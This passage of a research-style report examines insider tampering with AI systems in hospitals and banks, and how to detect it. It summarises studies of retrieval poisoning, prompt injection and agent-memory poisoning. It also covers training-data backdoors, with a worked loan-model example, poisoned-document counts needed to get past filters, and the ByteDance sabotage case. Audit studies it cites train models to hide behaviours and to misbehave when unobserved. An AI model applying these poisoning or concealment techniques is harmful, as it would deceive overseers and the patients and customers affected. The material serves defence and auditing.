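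An edit that changed one in 1,000 of the 14,910 conversations at Saint-Luc would have affected about 15, spread over many users who had no reason to compare answers. The Grok incidents, like the known sabotage cases, are therefore a poor guide to changes that nobody notices.

### Experiments with planted documents

Researchers test document stores by adding false texts and checking whether a model repeats them. An early and influential experiment, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the technical name for answering with retrieved documents. The researchers chose a question and a false answer, then added five texts for that question to a store of millions. The model gave the false answer 90 per cent of the time, and the defences in the study were not enough to prevent it.

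An attack that plants five texts among millions can succeed because the model receives only the passages that the software retrieves. If the software retrieves five passages, the planted texts compete for those five places, and the size of the store matters much less than how many good passages it has on the same subject.

Researchers disagree about how many of the retrieved passages an attacker must control. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when the false texts retrieved outnumber the correct ones. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested this more directly on 100 general-knowledge questions, with five planted passages. The model switched to the false answer on 90 questions, and 87 of those answers changed back when the researchers removed all the planted passages. It gave the false answer to 92 questions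 in total, including two it had answered that way before any tampering. When the researchers kept one planted passage at a time, at least one was enough by itself to get the false answer in 91 of those 92 cases.

Both results can be right if few of the genuine passages stated the correct answer clearly, because little would then contradict a single false passage. The newer result is more worrying for an institution, since an insider may need to alter only one document. The same study also checked 311 candidate questions for cases in which a model combined a genuine passage with a planted one to reach a false conclusion. It found two clear cases in one configuration and none in another, so the main danger seems to be a passage that states the false answer outright.

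### Medical and financial stores

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that look up similar medical images and their reports before answering. The researchers planted 40 entries, less than 1 per cent of each database, without knowing what users would ask. Performance fell by an average of 8.78 per cent across five models and five collections of chest X-rays and tissue images.

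That average includes many questions for which the software never retrieved a planted entry. On multiple-choice questions about one set of chest X-rays, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 81 with a clean store, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With the planted entries, it scored 70 or 72, depending on the search software, which was worse than the 75 it scored without any documents. When counting only questions where the software retrieved a planted entry, it scored 44. However, each model received only one retrieved entry per question, and a system that supplies several might do better.

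The models often used what they had learned in training to reject or correct crude medical errors. The planted reports worked better when they concerned matters on which doctors can reasonably disagree, such as how severe a finding is. This suggests that a model gives some protection against a false statement about a well-known drug. It can give much less protection against false versions of a hospital's own rules, such as which ward takes a certain kind of patient, because it has no other source for them.

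*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) tested two defences on a collection of 57,638 documents about financial questions and a general one of 2,681,468. The attacks were meant to make irrelevant documents appear in search results, and the paper counted an attack as successful if a search returned at least one of them. This measures whether a planted document reaches the model, not whether a bank would then make a bad decision.

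### What the defences cost

Several defences look for retrieved documents that are too similar to each other or unusually different from the rest. Yang and colleagues tried filters that removed unusual clusters of images or text, and another that removed reports that did not match their images. Searches still returned the planted entries about as often as before.

*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that some older attacks are easy to filter because their planted texts contain a copy of the question they target. Its own attack hides false content among ordinary material instead. Defences that discard whole clusters of documents can still reduce the attack's success, but they make the system much less useful for questions that depend on the document store. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports the share of genuine documents that its filter wrongly removes. A hospital would need that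 figure for any such filter before using it, because a missing guideline can also lead to a wrong answer.

GuardRAG's main tests used five planted documents per question. A filter that does well in such tests may still miss an existing guideline with one changed number, because the style, the author and almost all of the text are still correct.

### The access an editor has

The attackers in these experiments add documents and leave the genuine ones in place. An employee who maintains a hospital's guidelines or a clerk who files letters in patients' charts has different access from these attackers.

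| | Attacker in the experiments | Guideline editor | Records clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can add text | Yes | Yes | In patients' charts |
| Can replace the genuine guideline | No | Yes | No |
| Knows the likely questions | Exactly in PoisonedRAG; not at all in Yang and colleagues' test | Broadly, from working there | Broadly, for a given patient |
| Whose answers could change | Anyone asking a related question | Anyone asking about the subject | Staff asking about that patient |
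| Leaves a name on the change | Usually not | Usually | Usually |

An insider who can edit existing documents has the strongest position. Once the genuine passage is replaced, the system may have no correct passage left to retrieve, so the published success rates could understate what an editor can achieve on a single subject. A real store may also be small. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) describes a system built on about 300 national guidelines from NICE, which writes them for England, and notes that a hospital could swap in its own. A store that size may hold only one document on a given treatment.

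The clerk usually affects one patient at a time, but software like Saint-Luc's automatically fetches that patient's recent documents, so it may retrieve a false letter even if other documents match the query more closely.

Automatic updates can let someone who alters a guideline at one institution change the answers AI systems give at others. iatroX's software, for example, checks its public guideline sources for changes every day. If a system like this accepts updates without human review, an altered guideline could affect its answers by the next day.

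A model may also follow instructions contained in a document, because it receives everything as one text. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority, but they don't always succeed. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), 33 per cent of attacks on Grok 4.20 succeeded in AgentDojo, a test that plants instructions in the material an AI agent reads. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers this danger, including instructions hidden in clinical notes, often more pressing than tampering with training data. Someone with permission to write in a patient's chart can therefore sometimes change what the model does, as if they could edit its prompt.

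### An agent's stored memory

Some AI agents save notes about earlier tasks and look them up later. A bank's agent might record that a certain employer confirms salaries by telephone, then retrieve the note when it handles another applicant from the same firm. The agent searches its notes much as it searches documents, so a false note can affect later answers in the same way as a false document.

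In *AgentPoison* (2024), Zhaorun Chen and colleagues tested attacks on the memory or document stores of three agents, one of which answered questions from electronic health records. They altered less than 0.1 per cent of the entries so that the agent would retrieve false ones when a request contained a chosen cue. The attacks succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on average, while ordinary performance fell by 1 per cent or less. The researchers assumed that the attacker could write to the memory, which an administrator might be able to do, and put the cue into a later request, which any user could do.

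Some agents save notes from their conversations, so an insider needs even less access. Shen Dong and colleagues showed in 2025 that a user could get false records into an agent's memory just by talking to it, and that the agent later used them when answering other people. In the bank, a loan officer might tell the agent several times that one broker's income letters need no further proof. If the agent saves that as a general rule, it could also apply it to applications the officer's colleagues handle.

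A guideline usually has an author and a date, but a memory note may have neither, and staff may not know that the note exists. An institution can reduce the risk by keeping each user's notes separate, recording which conversation each note came from and giving each note an expiry date. A rule that applies to everyone belongs in the system prompt or the document store, where people can review it.

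### Version history and review

Text is much easier to inspect than parameters. Institutions can keep a version history that stores every earlier copy of a prompt or guideline, with the time of each change and the account that made it. Software can then show the difference between two versions, so a reviewer sees one altered dose instead of rereading 40 pages. Willison turned Anthropic's published prompts into a similar series of dated files, in which anyone can browse the changes.

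The reviewer still needs something to compare the new text with. A change from 40 to 80 milligrams looks the same whether it corrects an error or introduces one, so the editor should have to cite a source for the new figure, and the reviewer should check the figure against it. Every document also needs a named owner who is notified of every edit and periodically confirms that the text is still right. A second person should also be notified, in case the owner is the one tampering.

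xAI's July failure shows why the history must cover what the model actually receives. The approved prompt may be in perfect order while other software adds old instructions to it. An institution can record the complete input for a sample of questions and check that every fixed part matches an approved version. It should keep a list of the retrieved passages with each answer as well. If an answer later looks wrong, staff can ask again without any of the suspect passages, then with each one put back on its own, as the researchers did in *Prevented is Not Protected*.

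### Fixed test questions

In regression testing, software engineers rerun a standard set of tests after each change to check whether anything that used to work has broken. A hospital can do the same by keeping a list of questions with approved answers and rerunning the questions after every edit to a prompt or reference document. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, calls automated, continuous testing essential and says that tests need updating as systems change.

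How much such a test catches depends on how many answers the edit affects. If an edit changes a share p of answers and the hospital asks n questions chosen at random, the chance that at least one reveals it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An edit as clumsy as the one to Grok in May might change a third of all answers, and a hospital that asked ten random questions would then have a 98 per cent chance of detecting it. If an edit changed one answer in 1,000, the hospital would have only an 18 per cent chance of detecting it with 200 random questions, and would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

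Choosing the questions deliberately works better. If a store holds 300 guidelines with five critical limits in each, such as maximum doses, 1,500 questions will cover them all, and software can run those overnight. The approved answers should come from a separate reference, because answers copied from the store would change along with it. Someone other than the document's editor should hold the answers. A few questions should stay secret, because an insider who knows the whole list can make a change it doesn't cover.

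Models also word their answers differently from one run to the next. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* notes that some models have a setting that makes their output reproducible, and that reasoning models without it are harder to test for clinical safety. The hospital may have to ask each question several times and compare the doses rather than the wording. If it uses another model to mark the answers, it will need people to check some of the marks, because the automated judge in that study made a mistake.

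## Tampering with training and fine-tuning

Tampering with training is harder to undo than an edit to a system prompt or a guideline. It can waste weeks of computing time or give a model behaviour its owner did not intend.

The best-known accusation of sabotage of model training concerns Tian Keyu, a student who interned at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, from 2021 until August 2024. The company says he disrupted colleagues' training runs in June and July 2024. Neither ByteDance nor his former colleagues have said that he taught a model any hidden behaviour.

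### What ByteDance said, and what it denied

The case became public in October 2024, when Chinese social media users said that an intern had planted a virus in ByteDance's training system, involving more than 8,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) and losses of millions of dollars. ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with model training, but called those figures "seriously exaggerated". According to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024), the company also said that the interference had not affected its online operations or any other commercial project.

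Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, also reports the company's statement that the intern worked on its commercial technology team and had no experience at its AI Lab. The article's headline states the $10 million in damage as fact, but that figure comes from the social media posts.

In an internal notice of 5 November, ByteDance accused Tian of writing and altering code to attack a research project's training tasks because he was unhappy with how his team allocated resources. The notice appears in a 2026 report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业*. People inside the company told the site that ByteDance had at first left the matter to his university, but sued because he kept denying involvement, blamed another intern and complained to the police that people were spreading false rumours about him.

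A Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November 2024. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Mo and Goh reported for Reuters that a claim of this size against an intern was unusual. TechNode reported that legal experts had told Chinese media the amount was in line with direct losses such as wasted computing power. The claim is the best public guide to the company's own estimate of the damage, and it is about a ninth of the $10 million in the headline.

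### The judgment and the conflicting accounts

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still open in October 2026.

Reports differ on the total cost to him. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg, which saw a ruling, reported that he also had to forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of internship pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so it is unclear whether the forfeited wages are in addition to that sum.

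In a podcast in October 2026, Tian said another intern had been taking over colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team leader had changed nothing. He said he then stopped or stalled that intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. He called this wrong, but denied that he had wanted the computing power or that "poisoning" was a fair word for it. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) quotes him conceding that his conduct differed from the other intern's, because the other intern had administrator rights and acted more openly.

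Former colleagues describe much more extensive interference. Three of them say in a signed document that it lasted four months and affected two projects, first an image-generation study using no more than 100 GPUs and then a more important video model. 凤凰网科技 checked the witnesses' public profiles and found that two were joint first authors on the video project, so they were well placed to know what happened but also had reason to be angry about it.

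Both sides agree that he interfered with a colleague's training programs without permission. They disagree about how often, how many projects were harmed and why. The public reports of the judgment do not say what the court found on any of these points.

### Why sabotage can look like bad luck

According to the colleagues' document, the video team spent May to July 2024 trying to explain repeated training failures, and Tian attended meetings about them. On 30 July, a team member happened to find altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day, the team found more suspicious code in Tian's personal directory.

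Large training runs fail so often that a few extra failures may not seem strange. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, nearly eight a day. It attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, so an engineer on a similar project would reasonably suspect hardware before sabotage by a colleague.

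The training code and its software libraries, unlike the parameters, should stay the same throughout a run. A laboratory can therefore hash them whenever a job starts and compare the hashes with those of approved versions, which would expose altered code of the kind the colleagues describe. This check would miss someone who stops a program that is already running, as Tian says he did. To detect that, the laboratory needs a log of who stopped each job.

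### How a few examples can teach a hidden rule

Someone who wants to subvert a model needs the training run to succeed. They can poison the data by adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. If the examples link a cue to a behaviour, they create a backdoor.

A very simple loan model shows why this may take few examples. Suppose the model calculates:

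score = w × x + v × c

Here x summarises the applicant's finances, w is the model's weight on them, c is 1 if a certain cue appears in the application and 0 otherwise, and v is the weight on that cue. The model approves anyone with a score above 0. In honest applications the cue is unrelated to repayment, so v starts at 0. An insider then adds training records of weak applicants that contain the cue and falsely show the loans as repaid.

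If the model learns from one example at a time, a standard training rule adjusts v as follows:

change in v = learning rate × (label − prediction) × c

The label is 1 for a repaid loan, and the prediction is the model's estimated probability of repayment. Because c is 0 in every honest application, only the planted records change v, however many honest applications there are. Some applicants have finances that alone give a score of −2, which corresponds to a 12 per cent chance of repayment. With a learning rate of 0.1 and w held fixed, 29 planted records raise v above 2, and the model starts approving these applicants when the cue is present.

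The insider would need 29 tampered records whether the bank had 1,000 honest records or a million. Every application without the cue gets the same score as before, so a normal accuracy test would show no change.

Language models are more complicated because they have no separate parameter for each cue. Honest examples also adjust the parameters that carry the backdoor, which can weaken it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the number of planted examples still matters more than their share of the data.

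### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest had over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

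The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, in which a poisoned model would produce gibberish after a cue phrase. This would be of little use to most attackers, but it is easy to measure because the gibberish is far more random than the model's normal text.

With 250 poisoned documents in their training text, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the cue and still wrote normally without it. A hundred documents did not work reliably. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of documents needed stayed roughly the same across model sizes, while their share of the training text fell more than twentyfold. Earlier work had often assumed instead that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

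Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used fine-tuning to teach models a harmful behaviour. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which normally refuse dangerous requests, to comply when a cue was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The models still refused such requests when the cue was absent.

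This second result matters more to hospitals and banks, since few of them train a language model from scratch but many could fine-tune one. It also involves a behaviour that someone might actually want.

The researchers acknowledge limits to the experiment. The largest model trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in use, and nobody knows whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant beyond that size. Making a model produce gibberish is also much simpler than, for example, making it favour one company's loans without obvious errors. And the researchers put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, whereas an outsider would first have to get them there.

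Banerjee and Aarne cite another study, of 24 models, in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones. This supports the view that a model's size offers little protection against poisoning, but it does not show that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as models grow.

### What a filter would have to catch

Laboratories run their training data through filters that try to remove harmful or worthless text. To show how accurate a filter would have to be, Banerjee and Aarne start from the 250 documents and assume an average of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens in all. If a filter catches a certain share of poisoned text, the attacker must supply:

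tokens needed = 287,500 ÷ (1 − share caught)

They apply this to an imagined model with 5 trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on 100 trillion tokens.

| Share of poisoned text caught | Tokens the attacker must supply | Documents | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287,500 | 250 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 28.75 million | 25,000 | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 287.5 million | 250,000 | 0.00029% |

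If an attacker could place 250,000 poisoned documents, still a tiny part of the training data, a filter that misses one in 1,000 would let about 250 through, enough for the attack to work. Anthropic estimates that the 250 documents in the experiment contain about 420,000 tokens, which would raise each token count by nearly half but would not change the argument.

The weak part of the calculation is the jump to 5 trillion parameters, about 385 times the size of the largest model Souly and colleagues trained. The calculation depends on the unproven assumption that 250 documents would still be enough at that size. If the number instead grew in proportion to the model, the attacker would need about 96,000 documents without a filter and 96 million with the 99.9 per cent filter.

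Banerjee and Aarne also point out that their calculation leaves out false alarms. A filter that wrongly removed 1 per cent of the clean text would discard a trillion tokens, or about 3,500 for every poisoned token it caught. The same base-rate problem makes staff monitoring difficult. Researchers have also produced poisoned data that passes filters built to catch it.

The first row of the table matters most for insider threats, because someone who can add documents after the filter has run needs 250 of them, however good the filter is. An insider could also weaken the filter. To detect that, Banerjee and Aarne suggest regularly testing it on known bad samples. If these start to pass, somebody should find out what changed.

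### Why fine-tuning data favours insiders

Outsiders can add to the public text used in a model's first and largest stage of training. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that developers used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Banerjee and Aarne report that this let users get past the model's safety limits, but they call this kind of poisoning "spray and pray" because its results are so uncertain.

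Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, such as a hospital's discharge letters or a bank's past loan decisions. An outsider usually cannot add to these collections, but the staff who prepare them can. Because the data is private, outside researchers also won't be able to inspect it and notice something odd.

The datasets are also small. One engineer may assemble a few thousand examples in a week and could add 100 more in an ordinary day's work. If the results of Souly and colleagues carry over, 100 planted examples might be enough to create a backdoor.

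Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably also check this data less strictly than public text, because companies know that strangers try to poison text on the internet and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. The suspicion is reasonable, but they do not support it with a survey of what companies do.

The small size also helps the defender. Nobody can read 100 trillion tokens, but a reviewer who spends a minute on each of 2,000 examples will finish in about 33 hours. The reviewer needs to know the subject. A clinician, for example, might notice a letter that recommends the wrong drug. The institution also needs to make sure that the training run uses the approved examples. A hash of the reviewed dataset, checked when training starts, would show whether someone changed it after the review.

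### A model trained to ignore one user's alerts

Security teams receive far more alerts than they can investigate, and some use language models to discard the harmless ones. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) tested whether poisoned fine-tuning could make such a model dismiss every alert about one user, whom they called Alice.

The researchers created 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 harmless and 150 malicious, and set aside a tenth for testing. They also wrote 200 malicious alerts about Alice and labelled them all harmless. They put half of these in the poisoned training data and half in a separate test. They then compared how two small open models performed before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on correct labels, and after fine-tuning on the poisoned set.

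| | Llama 3.1 8B: overall accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen3 4B: overall accuracy | Qwen3 4B: Alice's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Correct labels | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned labels | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen interpret the last row as a reliable backdoor inside a model that otherwise looks much better than the original. The numbers could also mean that the untuned Qwen called every alert malicious and both poisoned models called every alert harmless. That would explain why two different models reached exactly 82.7 per cent, and why that figure and Qwen's original 17.3 per cent add up to 100. A model that calls every alert harmless would dismiss Alice's alerts without any hidden rule about her.

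The study is weak evidence for a targeted backdoor because it does not report how many malicious alerts about other users the poisoned models caught, which would settle the question. Qwen also dismissed 71 per cent of Alice's malicious alerts after training on correct labels alone, which further weakens the evidence.

The result is still a useful warning about testing, because when about 85 per cent of alerts are harmless, a model that never raises an alarm gets about 85 per cent right. A bank should separately measure the share of malicious alerts a model catches, and break that figure down by user, department and type of alert. A real backdoor for one user would then show up as an unusually low catch rate for that user, provided the test included enough malicious alerts about them.

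Karlsen and Eilertsen imagine a security team adopting a poisoned model from outside because it scores well on a benchmark. An employee who labels a bank's own alerts could poison its model more directly, and would have a motive if one of the alerts involved their own account.

### Experiments and estimates in medicine

An attacker can poison medical training data without using a cue. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced some of the text in a public training collection with medical misinformation and trained new models on the result. In one test they replaced 1 million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001 per cent, with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost about $5 to generate.

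The resulting 4-billion-parameter model gave 4.8 per cent more harmful answers than one trained on the original text. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on the standard tests for medical language models, so a hospital choosing by those scores would have had no reason to prefer a clean model.

The effect is smaller than in the gibberish experiment, where fewer documents changed a model's response almost completely. The simple loan model may explain the difference. Honest text contains a great deal about vaccines, which pushes a model back towards correct answers, but nothing that contradicts a cue found only in the poisoned documents. An insider may therefore need much more material to spread a false belief about a common subject than to plant a hidden exception.

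*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures* (2025), by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, analyses eight attack scenarios, including attacks on image readers, systems that draft clinical notes, and the allocation of organs for transplant. The researchers did not carry out the attacks, but estimated from earlier experiments that 100 to 500 poisoned samples could compromise a healthcare system whatever the size of its dataset, often with a success rate above 60 per cent.

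Those figures combine results from very different models and tasks, so a hospital should not treat 100 samples as a threshold for its own system. Other numbers in the analysis are based less on measurement. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would take six to twelve months to discover an attack, if it ever did, and that one compromised vendor could affect 50 to 200 institutions. Neither estimate can be checked against a real case, because there is no documented attack on a hospital's training data.

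Their account of who could tamper with training data is more persuasive. Many people in a hospital create data as part of their normal work, and any of them could make a false entry without technical skill. In one scenario, people attend fake appointments so that the notes become training examples, and no one has to break into a system.

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that privacy laws can protect an attacker by restricting the analysis that would reveal the poisoning. This argument seems most convincing when the pattern would appear only in records pooled from several hospitals. Privacy laws are a weaker excuse for a hospital that has not reviewed its own fine-tuning examples.

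### Records that become training data

Some people poison a dataset without knowing it exists. The European loan officers who kept changing an application until it passed wanted to get that loan approved. If the bank later trains a new model on those applications, the training data will include the officers' changes.

Suppose loan officers record an income of €2,700 a month for many applicants who really earn €2,400, and these applicants default more often than people who really earn €2,700. A model trained on these records will overestimate the risk of lending to people who report €2,700 and give honest applicants with that income a worse rating. The false entries would harm customers the officers never met, years after the original loans.

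A bank can reduce this by training on the first version of each application as well as the last, or by leaving out applications that passed only after several attempts. Both methods require the saved attempts, which is another reason to keep them.

### Labelling contractors

Many institutions pay outside workers to label images, mark transactions as fraudulent or write example answers. The model learns to reproduce these workers' judgements, even if they never log in to the AI system. Banerjee and Aarne advise laboratories to examine purchased data with particular care, and say that suppliers still lack good ways to prove nobody has tampered with it. A record of who labelled each example, and when, would at least let a customer remove one person's work.

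The usual quality check is to have two people label some of the same items and compare their labels. This works well against carelessness but can miss a small number of deliberate errors. Suppose a contractor labels 10,000 scans, deliberately mislabelling 50, and a second person labels a random 1,000 of them. On average, that sample will include five of the false labels. If honest experts disagree on 5 per cent of scans, the check will also produce about 50 innocent disagreements, making the five false labels hard to notice.

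The false labels may share a feature, such as the hospital or the type of implant. A reviewer who sorts the disagreements by such features is more likely to find the false labels than one who looks only at the contractor's overall error rate.

Contractors also compare pairs of answers from a language model and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second model that scores answers, then train the main model to get higher scores. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tested the effect of false choices in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024). Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons was enough to badly mislead the scoring model when a cue was present, but they had to poison about 5 per cent of them to get the backdoor into the main model.

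In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 5 per cent would mean 5,000 false ones. If 50 contractors shared the work equally, each would supply 2 per cent, so one dishonest contractor could not reach 5 per cent alone. A manager at the supplier or an engineer who can edit the finished file might. The result also suggests that a few hundred examples will not always be enough, since the extra step between the contractor and the main model seems to have offered some protection here.

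### Ratings from users

Some developers also train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Banerjee and Aarne note that this lets people without access to the company's systems influence a model by drawing out bad answers and then approving them. Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues showed experimentally in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that a single user could plant false knowledge in a model using only prompts and ratings.

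Ratings can change a model even when nobody intends harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company said a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably contributed, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

In a hospital or bank, the users are insiders, and there are far fewer of them than on a public chatbot. During the pilot at Saint-Luc, physicians rated only 47 answers. If a hospital trained a model on so few ratings, one person who added ten false ones would supply 18 per cent of the total (10 ÷ 57). A broker's friend in a bank's loan department could similarly skew the training data by approving every answer that favours the broker's clients.

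An institution could limit how many ratings it accepts from each person, but 47 ratings would be a poor guide to medical quality even if most were honest. The institution would be safer using low ratings to choose answers for an expert to examine, and training only on the expert's corrections. Those corrections are training data too, so someone else should check a sample of them.

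## Detecting and repairing a tampered model

A model trained on tampered data may still do well on every test its owner normally runs. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. On four standard tests, the models' average accuracy was within about 2.5 per cent of that of matching models trained on clean data. Scores on one test, which measures truthfulness, changed by up to 10 per cent in some models, but the researchers could see this only because they had also trained a clean version of each model, which a hospital or bank seldom has.

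### Why accuracy tests miss rare behaviour

An accuracy test samples a model's answers, so its chance of revealing a fault depends on how often the fault appears. If a model misbehaves on a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests include at least one bad answer is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for edited prompts. For a model that misbehaves on 1 input in 10,000, 1,000 tests give:

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.095

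The testers would miss the fault more than nine times out of ten. For a 95 per cent chance of the fault appearing at least once, they would need about 30,000 tests (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999), and someone would still have to recognise the bad answer. At a minute per answer, reading all the answers would take 500 hours.

The calculation assumes that testers and users send the model the same mix of inputs, which may not hold when the model has a backdoor. Suppose a loan model misbehaves only when an application contains an odd phrase. If no tester types that phrase, p is zero during testing, and 30 million tests would reveal no more than 30 would. Guessing the phrase is impractical even if it is short, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases.

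### Behavioural audits

In a behavioural audit, testers try to provoke hidden behaviour instead of sampling normal use. To test how well this works, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a country, and was then trained not to confess it. Another AI model questioned each version and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

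With an ordinary chat interface, the auditor made at least one correct guess in 35.5 per cent of audits. With the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, this rose to 58 per cent. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it. The tool helped little with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and then had the stronger training against confessing. Poisoned fine-tuning data usually consists of examples, so the success rate against an insider's work would probably be lower than 58 per cent. However, the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

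Testers can also search for the cue directly. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random candidates and the real cue, one at a time, into about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real cue came first in 14 of 28 cases. The search took some 3.6 million prompts per model. Hughes and colleagues had also put the real cue on the list themselves, whereas a bank could not assume that its list contained the cue. A high rank doesn't prove that a candidate is the real cue, because in one model 97 per cent of the random candidates also produced the behaviour.

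Brief training can reveal behaviour that questioning misses. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten kinds of probing prompt, each run 100 times, did not distinguish these models from clean ones. The researchers then trained both groups on examples that openly showed the suspected behaviour, allowing only a small share of the parameters to change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned to show it openly faster than the clean model did.

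The auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour to use this method, so it seems best suited to a specific worry, such as whether a model favours one manufacturer's drugs. Kane and colleagues have not tested it in a realistic audit.

### Inspecting internal activity

A language model calculates many intermediate values, called activations, before it produces each word. A backdoor can leave traces in these activations.

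Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the cue or the behaviour. It works partly because backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can reproduce fragments of them. The scanner extracts these fragments and checks whether any dominates the model's internal processing or makes its output unusually predictable. Partial or garbled versions of a cue often trigger the behaviour too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact cue.

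*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with backdoors that produce one fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That clean sample is small, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still pass all 13 about one time in 18. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and the scanner was less reliable on backdoors whose response varies, such as one that slants loan assessments.

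Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the cue for the hidden behaviour, so the imitator learns only the suspect's normal processing. The researchers then look for new prompts on which the two models still differ.

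They tried this with 518 groups of prompts, scoring the top ten results from 0 to 1 by how well they pointed to the cue. For a model that reacted to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the score was 0.74, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. For a model whose cue was a meaningless string, the score was 0.34. The method can point to the right subject even if no prompt contains the exact cue, but the researchers had deliberately included a few groups on related subjects. A hospital that knew nothing about the cue would need a collection of prompts broad enough to include some close to it.

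An operator could also monitor the model's activations while it is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites experiments in which simple classifiers almost always scored cases where a model was about to misbehave higher than normal ones. Even so, if misbehaviour occurs once in 10,000 inputs and the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every case of misbehaviour.

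### Comparing a model with an earlier version

If the owner still has the model from before the suspect training, auditors can look for what changed. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, put five backdoors into a model with 4 billion parameters, including one that made it bring up whales. They varied the training to create 12 test settings, some of them designed to make the backdoors harder to detect.

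Their best method subtracts the old parameters from the new ones, finds the main directions of change and uses them to rank about 72,500 words. A word that named the hidden behaviour appeared in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The researchers already knew which words to look for, but an auditor would have to decide whether "whale" mattered more than the other nine words in the top ten.

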